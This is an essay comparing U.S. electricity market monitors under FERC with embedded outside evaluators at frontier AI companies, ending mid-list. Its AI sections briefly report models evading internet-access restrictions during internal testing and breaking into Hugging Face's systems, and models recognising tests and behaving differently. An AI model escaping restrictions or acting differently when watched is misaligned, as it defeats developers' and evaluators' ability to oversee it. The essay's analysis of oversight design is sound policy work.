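# Could independent embedded monitors oversee frontier AI developers the way they oversee power markets?

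## What power market monitors do and why they are compared with overseers of AI

A market monitor is a team of analysts that watches a wholesale electricity market for abuse by the companies trading in it and for flaws in its rules. Each of the seven large regional electricity markets in the United States has one. The monitor sees offers and costs that competitors keep secret from each other. It watches both the power companies and the organization that runs the market, and it reports suspected violations to a government regulator, which for six of the seven markets is the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). The monitor cannot fine anyone, but FERC can impose fines and order changes to the market's rules.

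In 2026 several of the companies that build the most advanced AI systems began to let outside evaluators work in their offices and examine their internal systems, on terms that the companies largely wrote. Like power market monitors, these evaluators examine confidential material and report their conclusions to others, but no federal regulator backs them. Whether AI developers, or the companies that supply their computing power, could have similar monitors depends a good deal on how power market monitors work, including where they have worked badly.

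### How a power auction sets a price

Power plants often sell their output wholesale, to utilities and traders. In much of the country, these sales pass through auctions run by a non-profit grid operator, officially called an independent system operator (ISO) or a regional transmission organization (RTO), which do much the same job. The grid operator owns no power plants, but it decides which ones run, when and at what output, according to the American Public Power Association, which represents publicly owned utilities. It also manages the transmission lines and billing. It does all this under a tariff, the industry's term for the operator's entire binding rulebook, which FERC must approve. The generators, traders and utilities that buy and sell under the tariff are called market participants.

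Most grid operators run two linked energy auctions. FERC explains that in the day-ahead market, plant owners offer power for each hour of the next day, and the operator picks the cheapest mix that meets its forecast of demand. The result is financially binding on both sides. Because plants break down and the weather changes, a real-time market settles differences from the day-ahead result every few minutes.

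Both auctions normally pay every accepted seller the same price. FERC's *RTO in America* illustrates this with three plants. Plant A can produce 600 megawatts (MW) and offers them at $50 per megawatt-hour, plant B has 300 MW at $100, and plant C has 150 MW at $150. The operator accepts the cheapest offers first until supply meets demand. If the region needs 500 MW, plant A covers it alone and the price is $50. If the region needs 825 MW, the operator takes all of A and 225 MW of B, and B's offer sets the price for both, so A collects $100 for power it would have sold at $50. If the region needs 975 MW, all three plants run and each gets $150.

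The usual defense of paying A more than it asked for is that the margin rewards people for building cheap plants. Another is that, where competition is strong, a plant's owner has good reason to offer power at the plant's true running cost, because a higher offer might lose the sale and a lower one might mean running at a loss. FERC concedes that not everyone accepts the reasoning in all circumstances.

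That second defense fails when one seller is large enough to move the price. In the same three-plant example, with demand at 825 MW and each plant's offer equal to its running cost, the owner of plant A could offer only 500 MW and report the other 100 MW as unavailable. Plants A and B would then supply 800 MW, 25 MW less than demand, so the operator would have to call on plant C.

| | A offers 600 MW | A offers 500 MW |
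|---|---|---|
| Price per megawatt-hour | $100 | $150 |
| Plant A's profit per hour | 600 × ($100 − $50) = $30,000 | 500 × ($150 − $50) = $50,000 |
| Buyers' bill per hour | 825 × $100 = $82,500 | 825 × $150 = $123,750 |

Plant A sells less but earns $20,000 an hour more, while buyers pay an extra $41,250. Plant B gets $15,000 of that without doing anything, and the remaining $6,250 is waste, the added cost of running B and C in place of a cheaper plant. The cut is profitable for A only if it is large enough. Holding back 50 MW would leave the price at $100 and cost A $2,500. A cut of more than 75 MW brings in plant C, and one of more than 225 MW leaves the region short of power.

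The owner could raise the price just as much without pretending that anything has broken, by keeping all 600 MW in the auction and asking $200 for the last 100. Economists use the term "market power" for a seller's ability to profitably raise the price above the competitive level.

Real markets have far more than three plants, which makes the trick harder but not impossible. Prices also differ across the grid, partly because some power lines reach their capacity. When a line is full, the few plants on the far side may face hardly any competition, as in the three-plant example but on a smaller scale.

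A buyer who sees a price of $150 cannot tell whether a cracked boiler at Plant A or something else caused it. To find out, someone has to look at the plant's outage records, fuel costs and past offers. The plant's rivals should not see this information, because it would help them coordinate their offers. So the market needs someone who sells no power and can see every seller's private data.

### Where the monitors came from

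FERC has required grid operators to have their markets monitored since organized energy markets began in the late 1990s. Its Order No. 2000, issued in December 1999, encouraged utilities to hand control of their transmission lines to regional operators and made market monitoring one of the functions those operators must perform. From the summer of 2000 to the middle of 2001, wholesale prices in California rose to many times their earlier level, the grid operator ordered rolling blackouts, and the state's largest utility, Pacific Gas and Electric, filed for bankruptcy. Drought, expensive natural gas, and manipulation all contributed. FERC's staff concluded in 2003 that a supply shortage and a badly designed market had let traders, Enron among them, exploit the rules on a large scale. Congress responded with the Energy Policy Act of 2005, which, as the Congressional Research Service notes in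 *Electricity Markets*, aimed to make prices more transparent and to prohibit manipulation of energy markets.

Most of the monitors' present duties date from FERC's Order No. 719, *Wholesale Competition in Regions With Organized Electric Markets* (2008). A monitor must identify bad market rules and propose better ones, report on how well the market is performing, and notify FERC's staff when the conduct of a market participant or the grid operator may call for an investigation. The first duty covers cases where a generator earns too much because of a mistake in the tariff but may have broken no rule, so the remedy is to change the tariff.

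### Three ways to organize a monitor

FERC lets grid operators choose how to set up the job. Some employ an internal unit, whose members are on the operator's own staff. Others hire an outside firm under contract. A hybrid uses both, so that an internal team and an outside firm watch the same market. Western Resource Advocates (2024), an environmental group, listed the arrangements as they stood in January 2024:

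| Grid operator | Area | Arrangement | Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| PJM Interconnection | Parts of 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois, and Washington, DC | Outside firm | Monitoring Analytics |
| Midcontinent ISO (MISO) | Parts of 15 states from Montana to Louisiana | Outside firm | Potomac Economics |
| New York ISO | New York | Outside firm | Potomac Economics |
| ERCOT | Most of Texas | Outside firm | Potomac Economics |
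| California ISO | Most of California | Internal unit | Department of Market Monitoring |
| Southwest Power Pool | Plains states from North Dakota to Texas | Internal unit | Market Monitoring Unit |
| ISO New England | Six New England states | Hybrid | Internal Market Monitor and Potomac Economics |

ERCOT is the only market outside FERC's jurisdiction, because its sales do not count as interstate commerce. The Public Utility Commission of Texas and the state legislature oversee it instead.

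The outside firms have kept their roles since then. In *RTO Market Monitoring*, Potomac Economics says it monitors the same four markets, so one company has a role in more than half of the country's organized markets. Monitoring Analytics still covers PJM. In November 2026 it published its latest finding, *Market Monitor Finds PJM Wholesale Electricity Markets Competitive* (2026), which covers the first nine months of the year.

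Independence is a matter of degree in all three arrangements. An internal unit works close to the people and data it needs, but the organization it watches pays its salaries. An outside firm has its own management but still depends on a contract. Monitoring Analytics said in its *2020 State of the Market Report for PJM* (2021) that it was independent of market participants and of PJM's management and board, and that it answered to FERC for its work and to the PJM board for the administration of its contract. A hybrid gives the regulator a second opinion, presumably at a higher cost. Western Resource Advocates wanted hybrids for at least the first three years of any new market in the West, because two monitors would bring more than one perspective to the design of untested rules.

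### The AI side of the comparison

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI are examples, and all four took part in the pilot review that METR, a nonprofit evaluator, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. A compute provider supplies the chips and data centers used to train and run these models. Some companies, such as Google, are both.

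Until recently, outside evaluators usually got access to a frontier model only once it was finished or nearly finished, and only through an interface for sending it questions and tasks. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) argue in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that this misses much of the risk, because a good part of it comes from internal deployment, meaning developers' use of their own models, often unreleased ones, for research, software development and daily operations. In their main example, OpenAI's models got around restrictions on internet access during internal testing, before any customer had them, and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

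Testing the finished version could not have caught that, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behavior, adds that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on the model, such as whether the company's monitoring software covers every place the model runs. A model may also notice that it is being tested, which makes the test a poor guide to its behavior elsewhere.

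An embedded assessment is meant to fill these gaps. Evaluators work inside the developer, typically in its offices, with access to its systems, staff and documents. Charnock and colleagues set the standard at employee-like access, roughly what the company gives its senior alignment researchers or its own staff who do similar risk assessments. They point to inspectors who already work on site in nuclear plants, banks, slaughterhouses and drug factories.

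Power markets are a less obvious model than any of these, but they resemble AI in a way that slaughterhouses do not, because most of the evidence is commercially valuable information that the public cannot have. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) justifies embedding evaluators on the same ground, saying that the company cannot publish everything that bears on safety because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Anthropic therefore gives METR deep access and lets it publish its conclusions. Most market monitors are also private analysts who stay year-round, whereas many government inspectors come and go. They monitor the organization that hosts them, which puts them in the same awkward position as an evaluator inside an AI company.

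The comparison is imperfect in other ways. A grid operator owns no power plants and has no stake in which generators make money. A frontier developer owns its models, writes its own safety rules and earns the revenue, so it has much more to lose from an evaluator working inside it. A compute provider that rents chips to several developers looks more like a grid operator, with the developers as its market participants, although some of the biggest providers hold stakes in developers or train frontier models themselves. Finally, a market monitor can compare a plant's offer with what the plant costs to run, but no comparably firm number exists for how safe a model is.

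### Three questions to ask of any monitor

Rules, case records, experiments and company pilots are very different kinds of evidence, but the same three questions apply to all of them: what can the monitor see, who can punish or remove it, and what happens after it finds something?

A monitor needs information before anything else. Without a plant's outage records, it cannot tell whether the plant broke down or its owner deliberately withheld power. For AI, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than a hundred signatories, sets the minimum as the access that a developer's highly privileged employees have, including private conversations with staff. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged employee-like access in September 2026, but by November researchers were complaining that the actual program was far narrower, according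 to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

A host that wants to punish a monitor rarely dismisses it. The host can instead let the monitor's contract lapse, cut its budget, delay its data or threaten to sue, and a monitor that expects any of these may soften its findings without being asked. This drift toward serving the interests of those being overseen is called capture. The AI Evaluator Forum wants evaluators to be protected from retaliatory lawsuits, to receive pay that doesn't depend on their findings, and to have funding that would continue after an unfavorable report.

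A power market monitor that suspects a violation sends FERC a confidential report, known as a referral, and FERC decides whether to investigate. AI has no settled equivalent of this process. Charnock and colleagues consider having no formal procedure, or sending findings to a senior employee responsible for safety, the company's board, or a government body. Of these options, only a government body with the power to order a change would resemble FERC.

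## How power market monitors get data and test for abuse

Most of what a market monitor knows comes from records that companies submit to the grid operator, which needs them to run its auctions. A generator submits its offers for the next day and the physical limits of its plant, such as its lowest stable output and the time it needs to start. It also reports planned and unplanned outages. Companies that move power between regions submit schedules.

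In PJM, the largest of the seven markets, plant owners file a second offer based on cost. If a test finds that an owner has market power, PJM can replace the first offer with the cost-based one, which the industry calls mitigation. Owners would gain from inflating the second offer, so PJM's guidelines limit which costs count, and PJM approves each owner's fuel cost policy, which explains how the owner calculates its fuel price. Under PJM's *Attachment M* (2022), the market monitoring part of its tariff, the monitor reviews these policies for market power concerns, checks that cost-based offers follow them, and tells PJM if it thinks an owner should pay a penalty.

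FERC's regulations, at 18 CFR 35.28(g)(3), require every tariff to give the monitor "complete access" to the operator's "databases of market information", as well as access to the operator's staff. Any data the monitor creates from these records, even by rearranging them, must stay within the monitor's "exclusive control".

In PJM, a separate service level agreement covers the practical details of access, which FERC accepted in its *Order Approving Uncontested Settlement and Denying Rehearing* (2008). Under PJM's *Market Monitoring Services Agreement* (2024), the contract that PJM filed for 2026 to 2031, the monitor must also give PJM, on request, any data and analysis that PJM reasonably needs to understand the monitor's conclusions. This requirement is in slight tension with exclusive control, but without it PJM would struggle to answer criticism that it couldn't check.

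The contract also lets PJM inspect the monitor's physical and computer security every year and run background checks on its analysts. PJM must apply the standards it uses for its own staff in similar roles, and the monitor must replace anyone who fails. An AI developer would presumably want similar powers over people who can see its unreleased models. Holding evaluators to the same standards as the host's own employees makes it harder for the host to use vetting to keep out an evaluator it doesn't want.

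The bigger difference from AI is that generators have to submit records to sell power in the auction. A frontier developer can train a model and use it internally without entering any comparable market, so an evaluator may first have to find out which systems exist and what records the company keeps. Compute providers, at least, need usage records to bill their customers.

### Asking for more, and being refused

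Auction data show that a plant was out of service but not whether the boiler really cracked. For that the monitor needs records that the company keeps for itself. NYISO's *Data Collection and Disclosure*, the relevant part of the New York grid operator's tariff, lists what a company must produce on request:

- production costs, including fuel purchases, maintenance expenses and the plant's heat rate (how much fuel it burns per unit of power)
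- contracts or price quotes that support a claim of opportunity cost, meaning the income a plant gives up elsewhere by running now
- operating logs, including anything that bears on whether a claimed breakdown was genuine
- agreements that let one company decide the offers or output of a plant that another company owns
- other cost and risk data behind the benchmark that the operator uses to judge the plant's offers
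- the names of affiliated companies

Companies have to keep these records for six years. A company can contest a request for an item on the list only by arguing, in good faith, that the item does not belong there. It can object to other requests on the grounds that the work would be too expensive or that the data are irrelevant or extraordinarily sensitive, and the grid operator then tries to narrow the request or add protections. If the company still does not provide the data, the operator can start dispute resolution. The operator can also go to a court or regulator at any time to compel production.

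In New York, the grid operator makes and enforces these requests, even when the monitor is the one that wants the information. This works well enough when the two agree about what to investigate. I would not copy it for AI without changes, because the developer hosting the monitor would also be the main subject of the review.

In PJM's capacity auction, which pays plants for promising to be available in a future year, the monitor can itself request any information it considers necessary from any potential participant. Everything participants submit is "subject to verification by the Market Monitoring Unit". An earlier draft that PJM (2012) circulated made supplying requested data a condition of taking part in any auction, but the corresponding section of the 2022 text lacks that wording.

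Often the company sends its data, and the dispute is over what they mean. PJM's monitor calculates the highest price that each existing plant may ask in the capacity auction, and must try to agree on it with the owner at least 90 days before offers open. If they cannot agree, the monitor gives PJM its own figure and can take the matter further. For some inputs, such as a plant's expected breakdown rate or its opportunity costs, PJM's rules expressly allow the monitor to ask FERC to make the owner change an offer. The monitor cannot change the offer itself, so its leverage comes from being able to go to FERC.

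### Who else may see the data

PJM's members have no right to see one another's confidential data, though they may see composite data that does not expose any single company. In New York, NYISO's *Definitions* (2011) treat information as protected if revealing it "would present opportunities for collusion."

PJM's monitor must give confidential information to FERC or the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal regulator of futures markets, by the deadline in the agency's request. The monitor can ask the agency to keep the information secret. It must warn the companies concerned if the agency decides to publish the information or asks for comment on whether to publish it.

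State utility regulators have a slower route to the monitor's data. In PJM, a state commission first certifies to FERC that it can protect confidential data, then sends the monitor a written request. The monitor has two business days to notify the company concerned and five to deliver the data, or to set a schedule for anything that takes longer. Without the company's consent, the monitor may not release anything before the end of the fourth day. The company can use that time to ask for a meeting, and if the meeting doesn't resolve the dispute, it can complain to FERC. If FERC does not act within 90 days, the complaint counts as denied. The tariff presumes that requests for ordinary market data are appropriate but that requests for personnel files or internal emails are exceptional, which gives the company grounds to object to them.

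Other markets put tighter limits on how states may use the information they get. New York's monitor may not knowingly give a state commission information designed to help it bring an enforcement case, and California's monitor is under a similar ban. California's utility regulator gets around part of the problem by subpoenaing the grid operator every year, and the operator answers most of the regulator's requests monthly. No other state's regulator had asked the California operator for data, according to a draft of the Western Interstate Energy Board's *Market Oversight and Data Access*.

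The public gets the least data. FERC requires grid operators to release offers and bids within three months, unless it approves a different period, and to hide the bidders' identities. Outside economists can therefore study sellers' past behavior but cannot easily tell which company made which offer.

### FERC's own feed

Until 2012, FERC requested data from grid operators when it needed them. FERC's Order No. 760, *Enhancement of Electricity Market Surveillance and Analysis through Ongoing Electronic Delivery* (2012), replaced these requests with a continuous, non-public feed. Each operator under FERC's jurisdiction must deliver offers and bids, the quantities the auction accepted, each plant's output, and estimates of marginal cost (the cost of one more megawatt-hour). The feed also includes the purely financial trades that operators run alongside the physical market, and bilateral contracts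 recorded in their systems.

Two trade associations, the Edison Electric Institute and the Electric Power Supply Association, questioned whether FERC needed this data. They asked whether FERC meant to duplicate the monitors' work, and they worried that someone could obtain the data through a freedom of information request. FERC replied that it alone could look across all the markets at once, and that companies would have nothing new to file because the operators already held the data. It expected the exemption for confidential commercial information to cover most of the material, but said it could not prevent people from requesting it.

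FERC let each operator send data in its own format. A common format would have made the data easier to compare, but operators said it would take longer to introduce, and FERC accepted that it could lose details specific to each market. The American Public Power Association wanted FERC to make operators publish bids with the bidders' names after a reasonable delay, but FERC kept the data feed private.

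I think this order is one of the more useful parts of the power-market model for designing AI oversight. It lets FERC run its own screens when a monitor reports nothing, and check a monitor's claims against the underlying records. A regulator that received only an embedded evaluator's conclusions could do neither. A similar data feed would be harder to build for AI, because evidence about whether a model is safe is much harder to put in a database than megawatts and dollars.

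### PJM's three pivotal supplier test

The tests in all of these markets use competition as the benchmark for offers. The slides for Monitoring Analytics' *2025 Annual State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026) equate a competitive outcome with "just and reasonable" prices, the legal standard that FERC must enforce.

PJM's main test looks at who owns the available supply, before anyone considers how a particular seller has behaved. A supplier is pivotal if buyers cannot get all the power they need without it. PJM's version removes three suppliers at once, the two largest and the one under test, and compares what remains with demand:

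score = (total supply − two largest suppliers − tested supplier) ÷ demand

A score of 1 or below is a fail. PJM mostly uses the test when a transmission line is full, so "supply" means the power that could relieve that line and "demand" means the relief the grid needs.

In a market where five suppliers can offer 60, 50, 40, 30 and 20 MW, the total supply is 200 MW. The test for the smallest supplier subtracts its own 20 MW and the two largest suppliers' 110 MW, which leaves 70 MW. If the grid needs 80 MW, the supplier scores 70 ÷ 80 = 0.875 and fails. If the grid needs only 60 MW, the score rises to 70 ÷ 60 = 1.17 and the supplier passes. When the tested supplier is one of the two largest, the test also subtracts the third-largest, so the top three always have the same score.

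| Tested supplier | MW left | Score if grid needs 80 MW | Score if grid needs 60 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60, 50 or 40 MW | 50 | 0.625 (fail) | 0.83 (fail) |
| 30 MW | 60 | 0.75 (fail) | 1.00 (fail) |
| 20 MW | 70 | 0.875 (fail) | 1.17 (pass) |

This is a strict test. With 80 MW of demand, the market has two and a half times the supply it needs and would still have ample supply without its largest supplier, yet all five suppliers fail. The argument for removing three is that the same few companies meet in these auctions every day and can learn to keep prices up together without agreeing to. One objection is that the test catches many sellers who have done nothing wrong. This does them little harm if the cost-based offer is accurate, because an honest seller was offering close to its cost anyway. But if the offer leaves out a real cost, the plant might have to run at a loss.

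PJM's monitor can also use its judgment to propose that FERC remove an exemption from these price caps if it concludes that competition will not be reasonable, however many suppliers are jointly pivotal. However, according to GridBeyond, an energy technology company, the monitor has recommended that every plant that fails the test be committed on its cost-based offer, which suggests that some still run on higher offers.

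### Conduct and impact

New York, New England and MISO focus more on what sellers do. They test offers in two steps, and the operator replaces an offer only if it fails both.

The conduct step compares the offer with a reference level, an estimate of what the offer would be if the plant faced real competition. The estimate may be based on the plant's accepted offers in recent competitive periods or on its costs. The impact step tests whether the offer changed the price much. The operator's software solves the auction again with the suspect offers set to their reference levels and compares the two prices.

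New York's general thresholds have long been an offer more than 300 percent or $100 per megawatt-hour above the reference level and a price increase of more than 200 percent or $100, whichever is lower in each case. New England's thresholds are tighter in areas behind a full transmission line, at 50 percent or $25, whichever is lower, for both the offer and the price increase.

The choice of threshold matters a great deal. In the three-plant market from the previous section, for example, plant A, whose power costs $50 to produce, could raise the price from $100 to $150 by asking $200 for its last 100 MW.

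Under New York's general thresholds, A's offer fails the conduct step because the limit for a plant with a $50 reference level is $150. But the price has risen by only $50, half the increase the impact step allows, so the offer stands and buyers pay an extra $41,250 an hour. New England's tighter rule limits the offer to $75 and the price increase to $25. A exceeds both limits, so the operator resets the offer for the last 100 MW to $50, and the price returns to $100. A would also fail PJM's test if these three plants were the only ones that could relieve a full line, because the test removes three suppliers and no others would remain.

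Wide thresholds can be reasonable because reference levels are estimates, and a plant may have a good reason for an unusual offer, such as having just bought expensive gas. Operators tend to be more tolerant where many sellers compete and stricter where full transmission lines limit imports, which is sensible if competition is the main restraint on prices in the first case. However, a seller that knows the thresholds can still price just below them.

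All of this applies only to offers. If plant A instead reported the 100 MW as broken, there would be no high offer to replace, and someone would have to check the outage logs. PJM's capacity auction has a separate check for missing supply. When an owner fails to offer a plant that was required to be in the auction and has no approved exception, the monitor has two business days after offers close to determine whether the absence raised the price in any zone by more than 5 percent.

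### Who replaces the offer

The monitor usually supplies analysis for mitigation but does not carry it out. FERC bars it from administering the tariff or changing offers before the auction sets a price, but lets it provide the reference levels and cost calculations that the grid operator uses. In hybrid arrangements, however, the internal monitor may replace offers if the outside firm checks the quality of its work. Operators may also let a monitor mitigate retrospectively.

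Much of the replacement is automatic. The operator's software can apply the formula, the threshold and the substitute offer in the minutes available because everyone has agreed on them in advance and nobody has to prove wrongdoing first. That speed depends on having an acceptable substitute ready. An AI developer and its evaluator could likewise agree in advance that a certain test result would trigger restrictions, such as limits on internal use of a model, but they would have to choose the test and the restriction without evidence as solid as a fuel bill.

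### Markup

Monitors use the third measure, the price-cost markup, mainly to judge how the market is performing. The markup is the gap between price and marginal cost as a share of the price. An offer of $55 from a plant whose marginal cost is $50 has a markup of ($55 − $50) ÷ $55, or about 9 percent. Monitors often calculate the markup for the plants that set the price, on the reasonable view that those offers matter most to buyers.

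That can mislead. When plant A withholds its last 100 MW, plant C sets the price at $150 by offering at its running cost. C's markup is zero, although the price is 50 percent too high. A better method is to rerun the whole auction with every plant offering at cost, which gives a price of $100 and a markup of ($150 − $100) ÷ $150, or 33 percent. Researchers have used versions of this method to estimate markups across whole markets. It works directly if A withheld the power by asking too high a price. If A claimed a breakdown, the analyst has to decide whether the claim was true before adding the missing 100 MW back, so the result depends on the accuracy of the outage records.

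### What the data miss

These calculations don't show why a seller acted as it did. An offer of $200 might be an attempt to raise the price, a typing error or an honest guess about the risk of a breakdown. The reason hardly matters for mitigation, but FERC's rule against market manipulation depends on intent. The best evidence of intent tends to be in traders' messages, which FERC's enforcement staff can demand in an investigation. A monitor working from auction data will often have only a suspicious pattern, which it has to pass on to those staff. By contrast, embedded AI evaluators ask for access to private conversations and internal documents among their minimum conditions, but they have no agreed formula to apply to what they find.

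Monitors also may not see the positions in other markets that make a losing trade profitable. Suppose a trader buys 100 MW at a loss of $10 per megawatt-hour, or $1,000 an hour, and the purchase raises the local price by $2. If the trader also holds a financial contract on 2,000 MW that pays out when that price rises, it makes $4,000 an hour on the contract, for a net gain of $3,000 an hour. On its own, the physical trade looks like incompetence. If the grid operator sells the contract, the monitor can find it in the operator's records. If the contract is a future traded on an exchange, the position is in neither the operator's databases nor the Order No. 760 feed.

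Side agreements can also be hard to detect. New York can ask for contracts that give one company control over another's plant, but it first needs some reason to ask, and a private understanding between two traders may leave no document. In 2016 FERC proposed that traders report their ownership, employment, debt and contractual ties to one another, but it dropped the proposal in 2019.

Some costs are fully known only to the seller. A monitor can easily check fuel receipts, but it is much harder to estimate the value to a hydroelectric plant of saving its water for the evening, or to a gas plant with an annual emissions limit of saving some of its permitted hours for August. PJM allows owners to add 10 percent to their estimated costs, which covers some of this uncertainty but also gives a margin to sellers whose costs are certain. For nuclear plants, PJM's tariff calls for the owner and the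 monitor to agree on a risk premium. If they cannot, the monitor sends PJM its own figure, and if the owner still submits a different one, the monitor can report its concerns to FERC's staff.

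## The rules on monitors' independence and authority

A monitor may tell FERC that a plant owner's costs look inflated, or that the grid operator should not have accepted them. Both organizations can retaliate, and the grid operator also pays the monitor. FERC's main attempt to protect monitors is Order No. 719, the 2008 rule that defines their duties. It followed a 2007 dispute in which PJM's monitor accused PJM's managers of interfering with its work. In 2009 FERC answered objections to the rule in Order No. 719-A, which left most of it unchanged.

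### Reporting to the board

Managers who design and run an auction have a reason to dislike a report that criticizes it. If they also supervise the report's author, they can withhold a promotion or ask for a softer draft. FERC therefore required monitors to report to the grid operator's board of directors, and barred any managers on the board from overseeing the monitors. Managers may still handle the monitors' payroll and pensions.

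FERC had proposed an exception for hybrids that would have let the internal team report to managers as long as the outside firm reported to the board. The Transmission Access Policy Study Group (TAPS), commenting on the draft rule, pointed out that in some hybrids the internal team did the essential work and the outside firm had only a weak role. FERC agreed that the exception might defeat the purpose of the rule. The final rule requires any team that performs a core monitoring duty to report to the board.

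The board itself is responsible for the grid operator's success and may not welcome criticism either. Ohio's utility commission wanted monitors to answer eventually to a joint board of federal and state regulators, partly so that the operator's directors would not have to settle disputes between the operator and its monitor. FERC refused because it doubted that such a body would be legally straightforward or quick enough, or that it could preserve the close exchange of data between operator and monitor. FERC promised to step in if its reforms failed to make monitors independent, but rejected the Federal Trade Commission's suggestion to schedule regular reviews of whether they had.

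The same protection would be weaker inside an AI company. A frontier developer's directors are responsible for the company whose safety claims the evaluator is reviewing, so an evaluator who reported to them would be independent of the managers but would still answer to people who represent the company's interests.

### Money, staff and dismissal

A grid operator can also weaken a monitor by giving it too few analysts. FERC made operators commit in their tariffs to provide enough data, resources and staff, so a monitor that gets too little can accuse its operator of breaking a binding rule. But FERC set no minimum budget or headcount, and the operator still draws up the monitoring budget. Several commenters wanted the tariff to direct monitors to report any shortage to FERC, but FERC thought monitors already had adequate ways to complain.

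A group of industrial power consumers wanted FERC to require hybrids, arguing that an outside firm would be more independent. FERC replied that operators fund hybrids too, and that nobody had shown that any monitor performed badly because of its structure. This reply was reasonable, but it also implies that none of the three structures solves the funding problem.

Dismissal is the most direct threat to a monitor's independence, and FERC did less to guard against it than many commenters wanted. By the time of the order, four operators (MISO, Southwest Power Pool, ISO New England and PJM) had agreements that gave FERC a say before they could end a monitor's contract. The American Public Power Association argued that this kind of job security would make monitors' assessments more independent, and it wanted FERC to review contract renewals as well as terminations. FERC declined to impose review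 on operators that had not agreed to it, and said it would deal case by case with any termination that violated a tariff's independence rules. A monitor without a contractual right to review might therefore have to show, after being dismissed, that the dismissal violated those rules.

### Ethics rules

The ethics rules mostly restrict monitors' ties to the companies that trade in the market. Monitors and their employees may not work for a market participant, hold a material financial interest in one, trade in the market or accept gifts of more than trivial value. Only the grid operator may pay them for expert testimony or commercial work connected with its markets. An analyst who applies for a job with a market participant must tell a supervisor and withdraw from any matter that affects the company's finances.

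These minimum standards don't restrict where analysts work after they leave. An analyst who hopes to work for a generator next year could treat it leniently now without having applied for a job there. The American Public Power Association and Ohio's commission asked for restrictions on later employment, but FERC let each region decide whether to add them.

Potomac Economics, which monitored individual companies as well as whole markets, objected to a different part of the rules. FERC had said that a market's monitor could not also monitor a company that traded in that market. Potomac argued that this conflict was no worse than the one it had with the grid operator, since in both cases the organization it monitored was paying it.

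In Order No. 719-A, FERC relented, with conditions, partly because a monitor might learn useful things about the wider market from watching one company closely. FERC must have ordered the monitoring and set its scope, it must approve the contract, and the company must notify FERC before ending it, so that FERC can refuse permission. These terms are stricter than those FERC requires for the monitor's main contract with the grid operator. FERC was worried that the monitor might have to judge its own oversight of the company, but the conditions would work equally well to protect a monitor from an operator that wanted to get rid of it. They would be a reasonable starting point for an AI regulator's contract terms.

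### Who controls the reports

A grid operator may ask to see drafts of its monitor's reports and comment on them. FERC allowed this because it thought the operator's knowledgeable employees might catch errors. The operator may not alter the reports or dictate their conclusions, and the monitor can ignore comments it disagrees with.

The American Public Power Association opposed even this much. It pointed out that the settlement of the PJM dispute had banned such reviews of drafts, and it wanted the same ban everywhere. A review can correct mistakes, but it also gives the operator a private chance to argue for milder language before anyone else has seen the original. Requiring the operator to publish its comments would be an easy way to discourage pressure, but FERC's rule doesn't do this. Embedded evaluators will face a worse version of this problem, because an AI developer can say that it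 needs to check a draft for trade secrets.

### Three duties, all of them advisory

FERC's rule gives monitors three core duties: recommending changes to market rules, reporting on the market's performance, and referring suspected violations.

Monitors send their recommendations to FERC's staff, state commissions and market participants as well as to the grid operator, so the operator cannot simply ignore them. If a recommendation would reveal a loophole that traders could exploit, the monitor at first tells only the operator and FERC's staff, and should inform the others once the danger has passed. FERC does not expect monitors to check all of the thousands of existing rules.

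However, only the operator can file and carry out a rule change. If the monitor opposes a change the operator proposes, the operator has to tell FERC about the disagreement. Old Dominion, an electric cooperative, wanted operators to file the monitor's alternative alongside their own proposal, but FERC did not require it.

Under the second duty, the monitor produces an annual report on the state of the market and shorter quarterly reports. It must also make its staff available for regular conference calls with FERC, the operator, state officials and market participants. TAPS also wanted monitors to assess whether the benefits of organized markets were reaching consumers. FERC declined, saying that the job was monitoring rather than auditing. A monitor can therefore find that a market is competitive without having to assess whether it benefits customers.

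The rule calls for a referral whenever the monitor has "reason to believe" that a violation has occurred, but FERC later explained that monitors can use judgment. For example, a monitor need not refer a design flaw that is trivial or that the operator is already fixing, and when in doubt it should phone FERC's staff. This discretion is sensible, but it also allows a monitor under pressure to leave a problem unreferred without clearly breaking a rule.

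FERC keeps referrals secret even from state commissions. When the Illinois commission asked to be told whenever a monitor made one, FERC refused, saying that publicity would discourage companies from reporting their own violations or cooperating with investigators, and could harm innocent people. Because of this secrecy, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a monitor has stayed silent or FERC has ignored a referral.

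The monitor's inability to fine anyone can matter a lot, as a dispute over PJM's fuel cost policies showed. The monitor wanted penalties for every day an owner submitted an offer that broke the owner's policy, while PJM wanted them to start only after it had notified the owner. FERC (2019) recorded the monitor's calculation that penalties since May 2017 came to $771,202 under the monitor's reading of the rules and $66,591 under PJM's.

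The monitor warned that PJM's version would reward owners for answering its questions slowly. FERC sided with PJM. It reasoned that the penalty was meant to encourage accurate offers from then on, and that FERC's enforcement staff could deal with earlier violations through referrals. The monitor had argued that so many small cases would make referrals ineffective.

### Why FERC limited the monitors' discretion

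FERC began limiting monitors' discretion before it issued Order No. 719. In PJM's capacity market, a plant that failed the market power test could either submit its actual costs or accept a default offer that the monitor had calculated. FERC decided that this gave the monitor too much power and had PJM write the default into its tariff, according to Electricity Forum's *FERC approves plan to limit MMU's authority*. The monitor proposed to estimate each year what a new plant would cost to build and to file the figures directly with FERC, but FERC replied that only PJM could make such filings.

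Those figures help catch large buyers of capacity that offer their own new plants too cheaply to push the market price down. For a simple gas turbine, the tariff's figure was $61,726 per megawatt-year. An offer below 80 percent of that, or about $49,400, triggered a review. If the buyer could not justify the offer, it was raised to 90 percent of the figure, or about $55,600. The monitor asked the buyer for the justification, but the tariff set all of these numbers.

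In the draft of Order No. 719, FERC went further and proposed to remove monitors from mitigation entirely, for two main reasons. First, the law holds the grid operator accountable for applying the tariff, so a monitor that helps apply it is in effect the operator's assistant. Second, the monitor has to report on how well the market is working, and if it has been replacing offers, it is partly judging its own work. FERC added in Order No. 719-A that people tend to see their own actions favorably, and that it did not need to wait for an example of abuse before acting.

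Most of those who commented on the proposal opposed it. They argued that:

- grid operators have a worse conflict of interest, because a large company that dislikes mitigation can threaten to leave the market
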